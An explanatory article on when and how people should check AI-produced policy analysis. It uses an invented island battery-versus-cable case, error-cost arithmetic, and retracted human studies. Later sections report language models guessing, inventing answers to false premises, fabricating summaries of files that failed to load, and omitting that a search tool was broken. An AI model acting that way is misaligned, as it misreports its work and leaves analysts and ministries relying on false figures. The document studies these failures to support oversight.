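# Human checking of AI-written energy, economic and environmental analysis

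## AI in policy analysis, and what a human check is

Policy analysis means collecting and interpreting information to help a government choose between courses of action. In energy, economics and the environment, much of this information is numerical, such as the cost of a power line or the effect of a fuel tax on household budgets. Civil servants, consultants and academics usually produce these numbers with a model. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British officials on sound analysis, describes a model as a tool for studying part of the real world, often by turning data and assumptions into numerical estimates.

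AI systems now do some policy analysis, and most organisations that use them expect a person to check the output. People use "check" to mean anything from a signature on the cover to a full recalculation.

### Language models, agents and learned forecasts

A language model is a program that continues a text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains the mechanism to policymakers. The program splits its input into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers. It processes all of them together and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.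 The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the program over a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust it until it predicts missing or following words well. Further rounds adapt it to particular tasks and to human preferences. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all work this way.

Fourie and colleagues liken a language model to a calculator, but note that a calculator returns an exact number while a language model returns a plausible continuation of text. The comparison needs some updating for agents, which can run a real calculator. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as code and search. The model writes a command, other software executes it, and the result returns to the model as new text, which it uses to write the next command. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) describes such systems as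 operating autonomously towards specific goals with minimal human supervision. An analyst can ask an agent for a finished spreadsheet and get one without seeing the many steps that produced it.

A forecasting model trained on data need not handle language. For example, an analyst might train one on ten years of hourly electricity demand, with the temperature and day of the week for each hour. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the records, so it can learn that demand rises on cold evenings without anyone writing that rule. Analysts normally hold back part of the records and test the finished model on them. Even so, the Government Analysis Function warns of data drift, where performance falls because current conditions no longer resemble the historical ones.

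The older alternative is a solver, conventional software that computes a result, such as how power flows through a grid, from explicit equations that an engineer can read. The Government Analysis Function usually counts AI models as black boxes because it is unclear how they produce their outputs.

### One analysis from question to decision

In an invented case, an island runs short of electricity on winter evenings, and its energy ministry must choose between a large battery and a second cable to the mainland.

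The work starts with settling the question, such as whether the ministry wants the cheapest or the cleanest way to cover the shortage, and over how many years. In the British guidance, the commissioner (whoever asks for the analysis) signs a document that fixes this. AI can help the ministry find out what residents worry about. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) proposes a workflow that maps the concerns in large volumes of public discussion and indicates how common each one is. Researchers set the scope and framing before they see any results. The results represent the community that produced the text, which may differ a good deal from the general public.

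The next step is to collect the data, which are demand records, weather and manufacturers' quotations. Language models can search and extract data from collections too large for any team to read. Analysis Group's *The Art of AI*, a consultancy's account of its own services, mentions datasets of hundreds of thousands or millions of entries. It also says that if analysts first narrow down the documents the model considers, the summary becomes more detailed and coherent, but the risk of missing something important rises.

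The analyst then needs assumptions for whatever the data leave open, such as how long the battery will last or how fast demand will grow. When asked, a chatbot will offer a value for each and a reason for it. The Government Analysis Function asks analysts to keep an assumptions log, which records every assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it and who signed it off. If a value came from a chatbot, the analyst can't record who made the assumption until a person adopts it as their own.

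For the calculation, an agent can write the code that compares the two options, or prepare the input file for a solver that simulates the island's grid hour by hour. A trained forecasting model can supply the demand figures. The solver may calculate correctly and still return a wrong answer if the input file contains a wrong number.

Interpretation means working out what the results imply, such as whether a battery that comes out cheaper would still be cheaper if the price of lithium rose. Language models can summarise results and compare them with earlier studies. Fourie and colleagues add that analysts can use the models to look for biases in their own reading of the evidence.

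Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best in policy work, and some governments plan to rely on them heavily for it. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft federal regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that the system could do 80% to 90% of the writing, according to one person who attended. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

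The minister makes the decision but sees only the final results of the analysis. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that when software recommends decisions about individuals, such as who should receive a benefit, the recommendation often reflects a series of smaller choices the system has already made. Similarly, by the time the minister compares two totals in a policy report, a person or an AI system has already chosen the price year, the battery's lifetime and the list of options.

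AI is now commonly used in this chain, at least among consultants. In the survey behind the Management Consultancies Association's *UK Consultants Forecast Higher Growth* (2026), 77% of firms had built AI into their systems or allowed staff to use it, and 76% used it to find information and do research. The association's chief executive told Raconteur that around 69% of firms use AI for data analysis and about two thirds use it for written content. All these figures come from a trade body and describe its own members.

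Estimates for government vary more. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, announced a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, in which over 70% used AI. In the United States, Gallup found that 43% of public-sector employees used it at work, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026). The two surveys cover different populations, so they do not contradict each other, and neither measures how much AI output ends up in policy analysis. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of the British civil servants who responded said AI saves them at least an hour a week.

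### Plausible but wrong output

A plausible but wrong output is an AI-produced number, source, argument or model run that looks correct but is false or unsupported. The best-known kind is the hallucination, a statement that a language model presents as fact without support from either its sources or the real world. A common example is the fabricated citation, which refers to a work that does not exist. Other wrong outputs contain no invented statement. For example, an agent's code may drop every February from the demand records without producing an error message.

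Such errors arise from the way developers train and test models. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), carried by AAP, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. This is good news for the average reader of AI text, but it does not help a reviewer decide whether a particular table contains errors.

Obvious failures, such as a program that crashes or a table that gives a negative number of households, waste time but rarely reach a minister. In the Transportation Department's demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed regulation, but one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Someone who writes regulations for a living would be unlikely to miss that gap.

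A well-supported forecast can also turn out wrong. Say the island's analysts predict a winter peak of 70 megawatts, with a likely range of 64 to 76, and an exceptional cold spell pushes demand to 78. The data supported the forecast when the analysts made it, and by giving a range they told the ministry that they were unsure. The Government Analysis Function treats this sort of uncertainty as a normal part of any analysis. Suppose instead that the model had been trained only on mild winters and predicted 70 for a severe one, with no range. That forecast would have been unsupported even if demand had reached exactly 70. A claim should be judged by the support it had at the time, and the outcome is only a rough guide to that.

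Deliberate deception requires an intention to make someone believe something false, as when a consultant understates a cost to please a client. Calling an output plausible but wrong implies no such intention. Fourie and colleagues go further and call it a category error to understand language models in human terms at all. Whether an AI system could deceive in the full sense is disputed, but a person checking a cost table does not need to settle that, because they can find the wrong number either way by comparing the table with the original quotation.

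### In the loop, on the loop, or only answerable

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a person's involvement, but people use it loosely. Strictly, it means a person must review an AI output before anyone uses it. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, the human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. On the island, an analyst would have to approve each cost table before it enters the report.

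A human on the loop supervises a system that otherwise runs by itself. For example, an agent might update the demand forecast every night without an engineer approving each update, while the engineer watches a dashboard and can stop the agent.

The director whose name is on the report may do neither of these things and still be accountable for the result. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for every decision to which a language model contributed, and they hold that nobody can transfer this responsibility to the model. They separately ask that the model's output be checked against original sources. It makes sense to separate the two requirements, because a director can be fully accountable for a table that nobody has examined.

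Official wording does not always separate these roles. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Kramer Levin, define human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" and acknowledge that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. A capability that nobody uses would meet this definition but not the Australian one. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that for repetitive batches, such as converting scanned pages into text, reviewing a sample may be enough. This is sensible for scanned pages, although it leaves most of the output unreviewed. Oregon also asks that the reviewer be able to say honestly, before release, "I am responsible for this," but a reviewer who has only read the text could sincerely say that.

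The EDPS considers oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person formally reviews it. The reviewer also needs the power to make changes. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

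### Approving and verifying

To approve an output is to read it and agree to its use. To verify it is to test it against something independent of the model that made it. Suppose that an AI system has read the manufacturers' quotations and drawn up this table for the island's ministry:

| Option | Size | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 400 MWh | $300 per kWh | $120 million |
| Cable | 60 km | $2.5 million per km | $150 million |

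The first reviewer reads and approves it because the units are sensible, the totals look about right for projects of this size, and the text below the table recommends the battery, which is the right choice on these figures.

The second reviewer opens the quotations and recalculates both rows. The cable's cost is correct. For the battery, the manufacturer quotes $300 per kilowatt-hour for the cells alone and $420 for the installed system, including power electronics and foundations. At $420, the battery costs $168 million, and the cable is now the cheaper option. The error is material, meaning it is large enough to change a conclusion or a decision.

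The first reviewer could have checked the arithmetic and still missed the error, because 400,000 kilowatt-hours at $300 each do come to $120 million. The wrong number was an input, so the reviewer could have found it only by checking the quotation. Asking the same model whether its table is right would not count as verification either, because the answer would come from the model that made the error.

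The Government Analysis Function assigns checking and approval to different roles. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews the analyst's own checks, carries out more where needed and reports the errors. The approver looks at the evidence of that checking and signs off, and can do so without recomputing anything, provided that somebody else has. (The guidance uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that an analysis meets its specification. The battery row might pass that test if the specification asked only for a unit cost multiplied by a size.) The Function requires the analyst and assurer to be separate people even for quick or simple work. Under that rule, someone who prompts a model and reads through the answer is still the analyst, and an independent assurer still has to check the work.

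The Transportation Department's presenter seems to have had a lighter check in mind. One employee got the impression that the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product." Proofreading finds misspelt words and missing paragraphs, but it would not have corrected the battery's $120 million figure. Going back to the quotations takes much longer, and no ministry can do it for every figure. The Government Analysis Function therefore ties the amount of assurance to the complexity of the analysis and the damage an error could do.

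## The argument for checking before a decision is made

Having people check an AI-written analysis takes hours that a ministry could spend on its next report. Anyone who argues for checking before a decision therefore has to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes.

### UNEP's methane alerts

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) argues for human checks in *Spotlighting Opportunity* (2026), its report on using AI to find leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas. UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) looks for large plumes in satellite data and notifies governments and companies so that they can stop the leak. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘Human in the loop’* (2026), the report calls human supervision "indispensable" because AI systems learn patterns from historical data but lack the understanding of context that a decision needs, and because their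 outputs are statistical inferences rather than conclusive judgments. At least two analysts therefore independently review every plume that the AI flags. UNEP says on its data site that its experts also use satellite measurements and wind data to estimate each plume's emissions, with an uncertainty range.

In *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a press release from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), UNEP says that AI lets its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. AI-assisted work also picked out 80% to 85% of the confirmed plumes before an expert looked at them. Analysts presumably found the other 15% to 20% without an AI flag, and UNEP uses such finds to improve the models. The press release doesn't give the number of flags that analysts rejected, which is needed to judge how many false alerts the review prevents.

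IPUR, a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, gives similar advice. Its *Using AI to assess and manage environmental risk* (2025) lists many government uses of AI, such as detecting illegal deforestation and monitoring coastal erosion, but describes human involvement as critical because people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses.

### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument for checking policy analysis has six premises:

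1. AI-written analysis contains material errors often enough to matter.
2. Readers cannot see these errors in the text.
3. People discover them late or never, because nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy.
4. Decisions are costly to reverse.
5. A check finds enough errors to repay its cost.
6. Someone must be able to answer for the result.

How often AI-written analysis contains a material error depends on the task and the model. A system that copies prices from quotations almost perfectly may do much worse at predicting how drivers will respond to a tax. But even an error rate of a few percent is enough to justify checking the analysis before making an expensive decision.

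The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) notes that AI responses can be hard to distinguish from human ones. Reviewers of human work often look for signs of haste, such as totals that don't match or a half-finished paragraph, and look harder where they find them. A language model can write as smoothly about a wrong number as about a right one, so the reviewer loses these signs. The reviewer can still find the error by checking the text against its sources. Anyone who opened the battery quotation would have seen the wrong price within minutes.

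Methane leaks are a poor guide to how quickly people discover errors, because someone can go and look at a leak. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes plumes that appeared in satellite images over an offshore oil complex in Azerbaijan in the summer of 2024. Within a few weeks, the operator installed gas lines to recover the gas from two of the sources. In this case and three others, in Libya, Argentina and Oman, the model's detections and non-detections agreed with the feedback the MARS team received.

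A policy estimate rarely gets such a test. Suppose the island's ministry expects a new fuel tax to cut petrol sales by 5%, and sales fall by 3%. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and a drop in the oil price pushed sales back up. To find out, the ministry would need to know what the island's sales would have been that year without the tax. Economists call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. They can estimate it, for example from a similar island that has no such tax, but this can take years, and the new analysis may also contain errors. Forecasts of things that are measured later don't have this problem. The battery's price will be on the invoice, and next winter's peak demand will be in the grid operator's records.

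Decisions also differ in how hard they are to reverse. The island can't return an undersea cable once a ship has laid it. If the ministry has only published a consultation paper with a wrong figure, it can issue a corrected version the same day. A tax rate is easy to change, but some households may already have bought a different car because of it.

Someone needs to be able to answer for the result, however rarely the analysis is wrong. Drivers can reasonably ask why the fuel tax is 10 cents and not 5, and someone at the ministry should be able to tell them. The law sometimes requires this. A director who signed the report without checking it can take the blame for the figure but can't explain it. This need therefore only supports checks that leave a person understanding the analysis. A second AI system that reported "no errors found" wouldn't be enough, however accurate it was.

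### When a check pays

Whether a check repays its cost is a matter of arithmetic. It does so when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the analysis contains a material error, d is the detection rate, L is the loss that the ministry avoids by catching the error, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose p is 5%, d is 60%, L is $2 million and c is $20,000. On average, five out of 100 such reports contain a material error, and the check finds three of them. Catching those three saves $6 million, or $60,000 per report. Each check costs $20,000, so the ministry's net gain is $40,000 per report.

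If the other values stay the same, the check breaks even at a detection rate of 20%, or at an error rate of about 1.7%. These thresholds are useful because a ministry rarely knows p or d exactly. It may not know whether its reviewers catch 40% or 70% of errors, but this check is worth doing at either rate.

The ministry can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. After one check, 2% of reports still contain a material error. A second check with the same detection rate would save another $24,000 per report, slightly more than it costs. A third would save $9,600, so the ministry should skip it. This assumes that each new check is as likely to find the remaining errors as the first one was to find the original ones. If a second person reads the same text in the same way, they will probably miss what the first reader missed, and even the second check may not be worth its cost.

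L is easy to overestimate. In the island's cost table, a wrong unit cost made a $168 million battery look cheaper than a $150 million cable. If the ministry bought the battery, it would lose $18 million, not the full $168 million, because it needed one or the other anyway. If the supplier's contract stated the full price, the ministry would notice before signing and lose only the weeks it had spent on the wrong option. The burden of checking is also easy to misjudge, usually by leaving out the delay to the decision and the hours analysts spend defending numbers that were right.

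The rule treats every loss as an average amount of money. A ministry might reasonably pay more than the rule allows to avoid a rare disaster, such as a blackout in a cold week, or to avoid a mistake that mostly hurts people who can't afford the loss.

### Human analysis fails too

The strongest objection is that people also make material errors, which other people often miss. Before language models existed, ministries relied on human analysis, much of which reached the minister after a fairly light review. If that was acceptable, it's not obvious why AI-written analysis should face a stricter review. Two well-known economic studies show how much can go wrong without AI.

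In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt. They reported that in the decades after the Second World War, economies with debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians who wanted to cut deficits cited the study, including Paul Ryan, who chaired the US House Budget Committee, and Olli Rehn, the EU's commissioner for economic affairs.

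Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. The economists then sent him their spreadsheet. One of its formulas stopped five rows too early, so the average left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), by Herndon and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, recalculated average growth as 2.2%, compared with −0.1% in the original study.

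The famous missing rows explain only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. Most of the rest came from leaving out some years of data and from giving each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand's single year in the average, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years of British data. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting. They also pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt after the correction. In Herndon's figures, it falls from 3.2% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP to 2.2% above that. A reviewer can find a formula that stops too early by opening the file, but weighting countries takes judgement, and competent economists may still disagree about it after seeing the same spreadsheet.

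The other study is "The economic commitment of climate change", which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used historical data from regions within countries to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that by the middle of the century, world income would be 19% lower than without climate change. By 2100, under high emissions, the loss would reach about 62%, roughly three times what earlier studies had found. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, one anonymous peer reviewer found the paper well explained but wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results." The reviewer approved it after an exchange with the authors.

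The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, then adopted the study's damage function, a formula that turns changes in the climate into economic losses. NGFS (2024) reported that the new function had significantly increased the estimated losses in its scenarios. The Daily Herald reports that the US government and the World Bank also used the analysis and its data for financial planning. Other publications had cited the paper 168 times by the time the authors retracted it, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

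Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the main error by removing one country at a time from the data and repeating the calculation. Almost every removal changed the result only slightly, but removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. They looked closely at the Uzbek figures only after seeing this, and found that GDP fell by almost 90% in 2000. In the World Bank's figures, the Uzbek economy grew by about 4% that year.

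PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the fall. The Uzbek data for 1995 to 1999 had been converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the series showed a jump between 1999 and 2000 that did not occur in the economy.

In a separate critique in *Matters Arising*, Christof Schötz (2025), who works partly at PIK himself, argued that the study had underestimated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so a thousand regions contain less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated data points would. He argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction.

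The authors corrected the Uzbek data, changed how they controlled for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate of the loss by 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method as well as the data. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took full responsibility for the "original oversight" and said they would submit a new version. Everyone agrees that the data contained an error, but they disagree about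 how much it changed the central estimate. If Hsiang is right, the loss is nearer 6% than 17%, but the authors think their main conclusions hold.

The central banks had to respond before this was settled, and the NGFS posted a disclaimer in August 2025. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind when interpreting the scenarios, although results that didn't include the study's physical losses were unaffected. It planned a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. blames the journal for part of the delay, saying in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (Pielke, 2025) that *Nature* took more than 18 months to retract the paper after learning of its flaws. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that a dispute about the true damage figure doesn't remove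 the threat from climate change. That seems right, but a bank that used the 19% figure to plan its lending still needs to know whether it should have been 6%.

Testing the result by removing one country at a time takes little work for anyone who has the data and code. By the rule above, the test would have been worth running before publication, and again before the NGFS adopted the damage function. Hindsight partly explains why checking looks so effective here. The test seems like the obvious one because it found the error, but a reviewer in 2024 would have had many others to choose from. In July 2024, *Nature* corrected some rows of data in the same paper that had decimals instead of percentage points. People noticed that misprint within three months of publication, but took another year to notice the problem with Uzbekistan.

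These cases undermine any rule that requires checks only when AI wrote the analysis, but they don't undermine checking itself. In both, experts had read and accepted the work, and someone found the errors only by redoing the calculations. The inequality has no term for who wrote the report, so authorship matters only if it changes the error rate, the detection rate, the loss or the cost.

### Models that nobody can test in time

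Governments often use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, to compare policies over a century. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called such models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers arbitrarily choose important inputs such as the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. He also found no theory or data behind the formulas for climate damage, and thought that nothing could be learned from the models about the risk of a catastrophe.

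The University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published a more recent critical report, which gathered the opinions of 68 climate scientists. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) quotes the report's lead author, Jesse Abrams, saying that current models assume "the future will behave like the past" and systematically underestimate the damage. Hsiang's group, by contrast, had argued that the *Nature* study's estimate was far too high.

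If these critics are right, checking has a limited effect on such work. A reviewer can confirm that an agent entered the right fuel prices and that the solver reproduces the published result. The result may still be a poor guide to 2080 because the model leaves out whatever will matter most by then. Reviewers would catch almost none of these errors because they can't look up the true answer. It would make more sense to publish a wide range and choose policies that the government can change later than to pay for a third review of the inputs.

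### Does AI make checking more important?

People who want stricter checks on AI-written analysis can reply that AI changes the situation in several ways, even if human analysts make as many errors per report.

One change is the number of reports. If a ministry used to commission 20 reports a year and now produces 200 with the same 5% error rate, it gets ten reports with a material error instead of one. Unless it hires more reviewers, they have a tenth of the time for each report. But the 180 additional reports may replace guesses, and a report with a 5% chance of a material error is probably better than a guess. UNEP still reviews every flag, although its analysts now process at least 12 times as much data, because the software discards most of the images before anyone looks at them. A ministry that must review 200 finished reports can't reduce its workload this way.

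Another reply is that all users of one model can share its errors. If ten ministries hire ten different analysts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting a figure wrong, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten trillion. If all ten instead ask one model that has the same 5% chance of error and gives them all the same answer, the chance that all ten get it wrong is 5%, and the agreement between their reports will look like confirmation. In practice the difference is smaller, because human analysts read the same textbooks and a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. Shared errors are not new, since all users of the NGFS scenarios relied on one damage function. This had an advantage when an error in the function came to light, because the NGFS could warn everyone with a single statement.

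The last reply is that no analyst may be able to explain the result. Reinhart and Rogoff could say why they had weighted countries equally, and the Potsdam researchers could trace the Uzbek figures to a conversion. An official who asked an agent for a cost estimate may know only what they asked for. They can ask the model why it chose a number, but the answer is new text and may not describe how the model produced it. IPUR notes that government agencies often rely on a vendor for both the AI system and the technical expertise, so the people who understand the system may not work for the agency.

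This reply is weaker if the ministry saves the agent's code, inputs and intermediate results. Such a record can be more complete than the memory of an analyst who left two years ago. An analyst's explanation can also be sincere and wrong. If someone had asked Reinhart and Rogoff in 2011 which countries were in their average, their answer would have been both. The argument is strongest for a ministry that keeps only the finished report.

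### If models keep improving

Some people expect that better models will make routine checks unnecessary, even if the models still make some errors. If the error rate in the earlier example falls from 5% to 1%, the expected gain from a check falls from $60,000 to $12,000, which is less than the check's $20,000 cost. Checking every report would then waste money unless an error could cost at least $3.3 million. Hallucinations have already become less common, and a human reviewer may also introduce an error by changing a number that was right.

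This is a good argument, and anyone who accepts the cost rule has to accept it when the error rate is low enough. But a ministry can't tell whether the rate is that low from how good the reports look, so it has to check some of them thoroughly. If it checks 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no material error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that the check would have found any error present. If the check would find only 60% of errors, the ministry needs to check about 500 reports. At $20,000 each, that would cost $10 million, so it would make sense for ministries to share the work. They would have to repeat at least some of it when the developer released a new version of the model or they gave it a different kind of task.

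The other values in the rule may also change. If developers remove the most obvious errors first, the rest will be harder to find, and the detection rate will fall along with the error rate. Checking would then be even less worthwhile under the rule, although each remaining error would do as much damage as before. Ministries may also trust a better model with larger decisions, which raises the loss from each error. In UNRIC's interview *AI and the environment*, the interviewee hopes newer reasoning models will be more accurate but expects they can still hallucinate, and advises colleagues never to assume that AI-generated content is entirely reliable.

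A ministry with a very accurate model could reasonably stop checking routine tables and have its reviewers check only random samples and the analysis behind expensive decisions. It would still need someone who could explain its decisions to the people they affect, such as telling a driver why the fuel tax is 10 cents.

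## How language models produce wrong answers that read like right ones

Language models have become more accurate, but a ministry that wants to check their work less also needs to know what kinds of error remain. Some errors come from how a model generates text, and others from how developers train and test it. A misleading question or a file that failed to open can also lead to errors.

### Likely text and rare facts

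A language model generates a likely continuation of a text whether or not its training text contained the answer. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" gets nearly all the probability because the training text repeats that fact many times. The price of a particular cable to a small island may have appeared in only one regulator's filing, or nowhere. Tokens that form a price still get the most probability because the question calls for one, so the model answers with an amount in the right currency and of a sensible size.

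Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can use a language model for the judging task by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often misjudges statements in this way, it must also often write false ones. For a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, they prove that

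error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is measured on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the first stage of training tends to keep small. For a birthday, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. If the training text doesn't contain someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the others, so the misjudgement rate is high and the model will mostly write wrong dates.

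The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning resembles a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If the surveyors saw many species only once, they probably missed many others. Policy analysis depends heavily on similarly rare facts, such as the price in one contract or the emissions of one power station.

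The proof assumes that all the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out a related limit of an earlier version of the theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. In that version, a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains, so a model that repeated an outdated battery price from a trade magazine would count as accurate. Real training text contains many errors of this kind, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the minimum in their proof.

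Models also make mistakes when the question contains everything they need. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It works with tokens, which can be several letters long. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Agents that run a calculator avoid many similar errors in arithmetic, but a calculator doesn't help when a price they need is missing.

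### Why the wording gives nothing away

A language model learns the patterns of grammar, and of how reports present costs, well from millions of documents. But from other prices it can learn only a rough range for the price of a particular battery. Its sentence will therefore read correctly whether or not the price is right.

Human authors usually become vaguer when they don't know something. An analyst who had not seen the quotation might write "roughly $300 to $450" or leave a gap. Readers used to this take a precise figure as a sign that somebody looked it up, but a language model can produce one without looking anything up.

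Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a title that would suit a computer scientist and a year (2002, 2005 or 2007). All the titles and years were wrong, although ChatGPT named the right university. Someone who had asked only one chatbot would have had a complete reference and, without the conflicting answers from the other two, no reason to doubt it.

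### The arithmetic of guessing

Developers use the later rounds of training partly to make a model state fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this works less well than it could because most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The average score from answering is then

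p − k(1 − p)

and abstaining scores 0. Answering pays when p > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% confidence |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose two models each know 60 of the 100 answers in a test. On the other 40 questions, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and gets four right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. If the penalty is three points per wrong answer, the second model loses 108 points for its 36 wrong answers and ends up at −44, while the first still has 60. A developer who ranks the models without a penalty will choose the one that guesses.

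Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that the instructions for these tests state a penalty for wrong answers, such as three points, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They think adding separate tests for hallucination won't help much as long as the best-known rankings reward guessing.

This explains why developers might tolerate guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the tests. A developer can penalise wrong answers in training even if public rankings don't. The right penalty also depends on how the model is used. In brainstorming, a wrong suggestion does almost no harm. In the island's cost table, an analyst who finds a blank cell will go to the quotation, but a wrong price may lead the ministry to buy the wrong thing. The ministry can put a confidence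 threshold in its instructions to the model, but it would have to test whether the model keeps to it.

### False premises and missing documents

A language model may accept a false assumption in a question and build its answer on it. Suppose an official asks why the island's 2019 evening tariff reduced peak demand, when no such tariff took effect. A model may reply that households moved their laundry to the night and charged their cars later. A tariff could plausibly have these effects, so the answer is convincing to anyone who also believes the tariff took effect. The model is probably more likely to explain the effect than to say the tariff didn't exist, because explanations follow such questions far more often than denials do in ordinary text.

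*PhantomBench* (2026) tests this with concepts that don't exist. The models invented an answer in 33.4% of cases when asked what the concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. This suggests they could often recognise a fake concept, but were less likely to do so when the question assumed it was real. The rate varied by model, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained most on fake concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones do better on other tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises in a deliberately hard test in 2026, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

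A model can also invent the contents of a document that failed to load. If it has only a request for a summary and a file name such as "battery quotation 2026", a summary with a price, a warranty and a delivery date is a likely continuation of that text. Anthropic tests its models with prompts that refer to missing material. According to CCStartup (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 responded honestly to 91.8% of these prompts and to 89.5% of requests for an unavailable tool. Mythos Preview responded honestly to 93.8% and 84.8%, respectively.

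OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken. The test measures how often the final answer doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, so developers can evidently reduce this error a great deal. Ordinary software outside the model can also guard against it with a simple check that stops the task when a file is empty or a search returns an error.

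### Early errors in an agent's work

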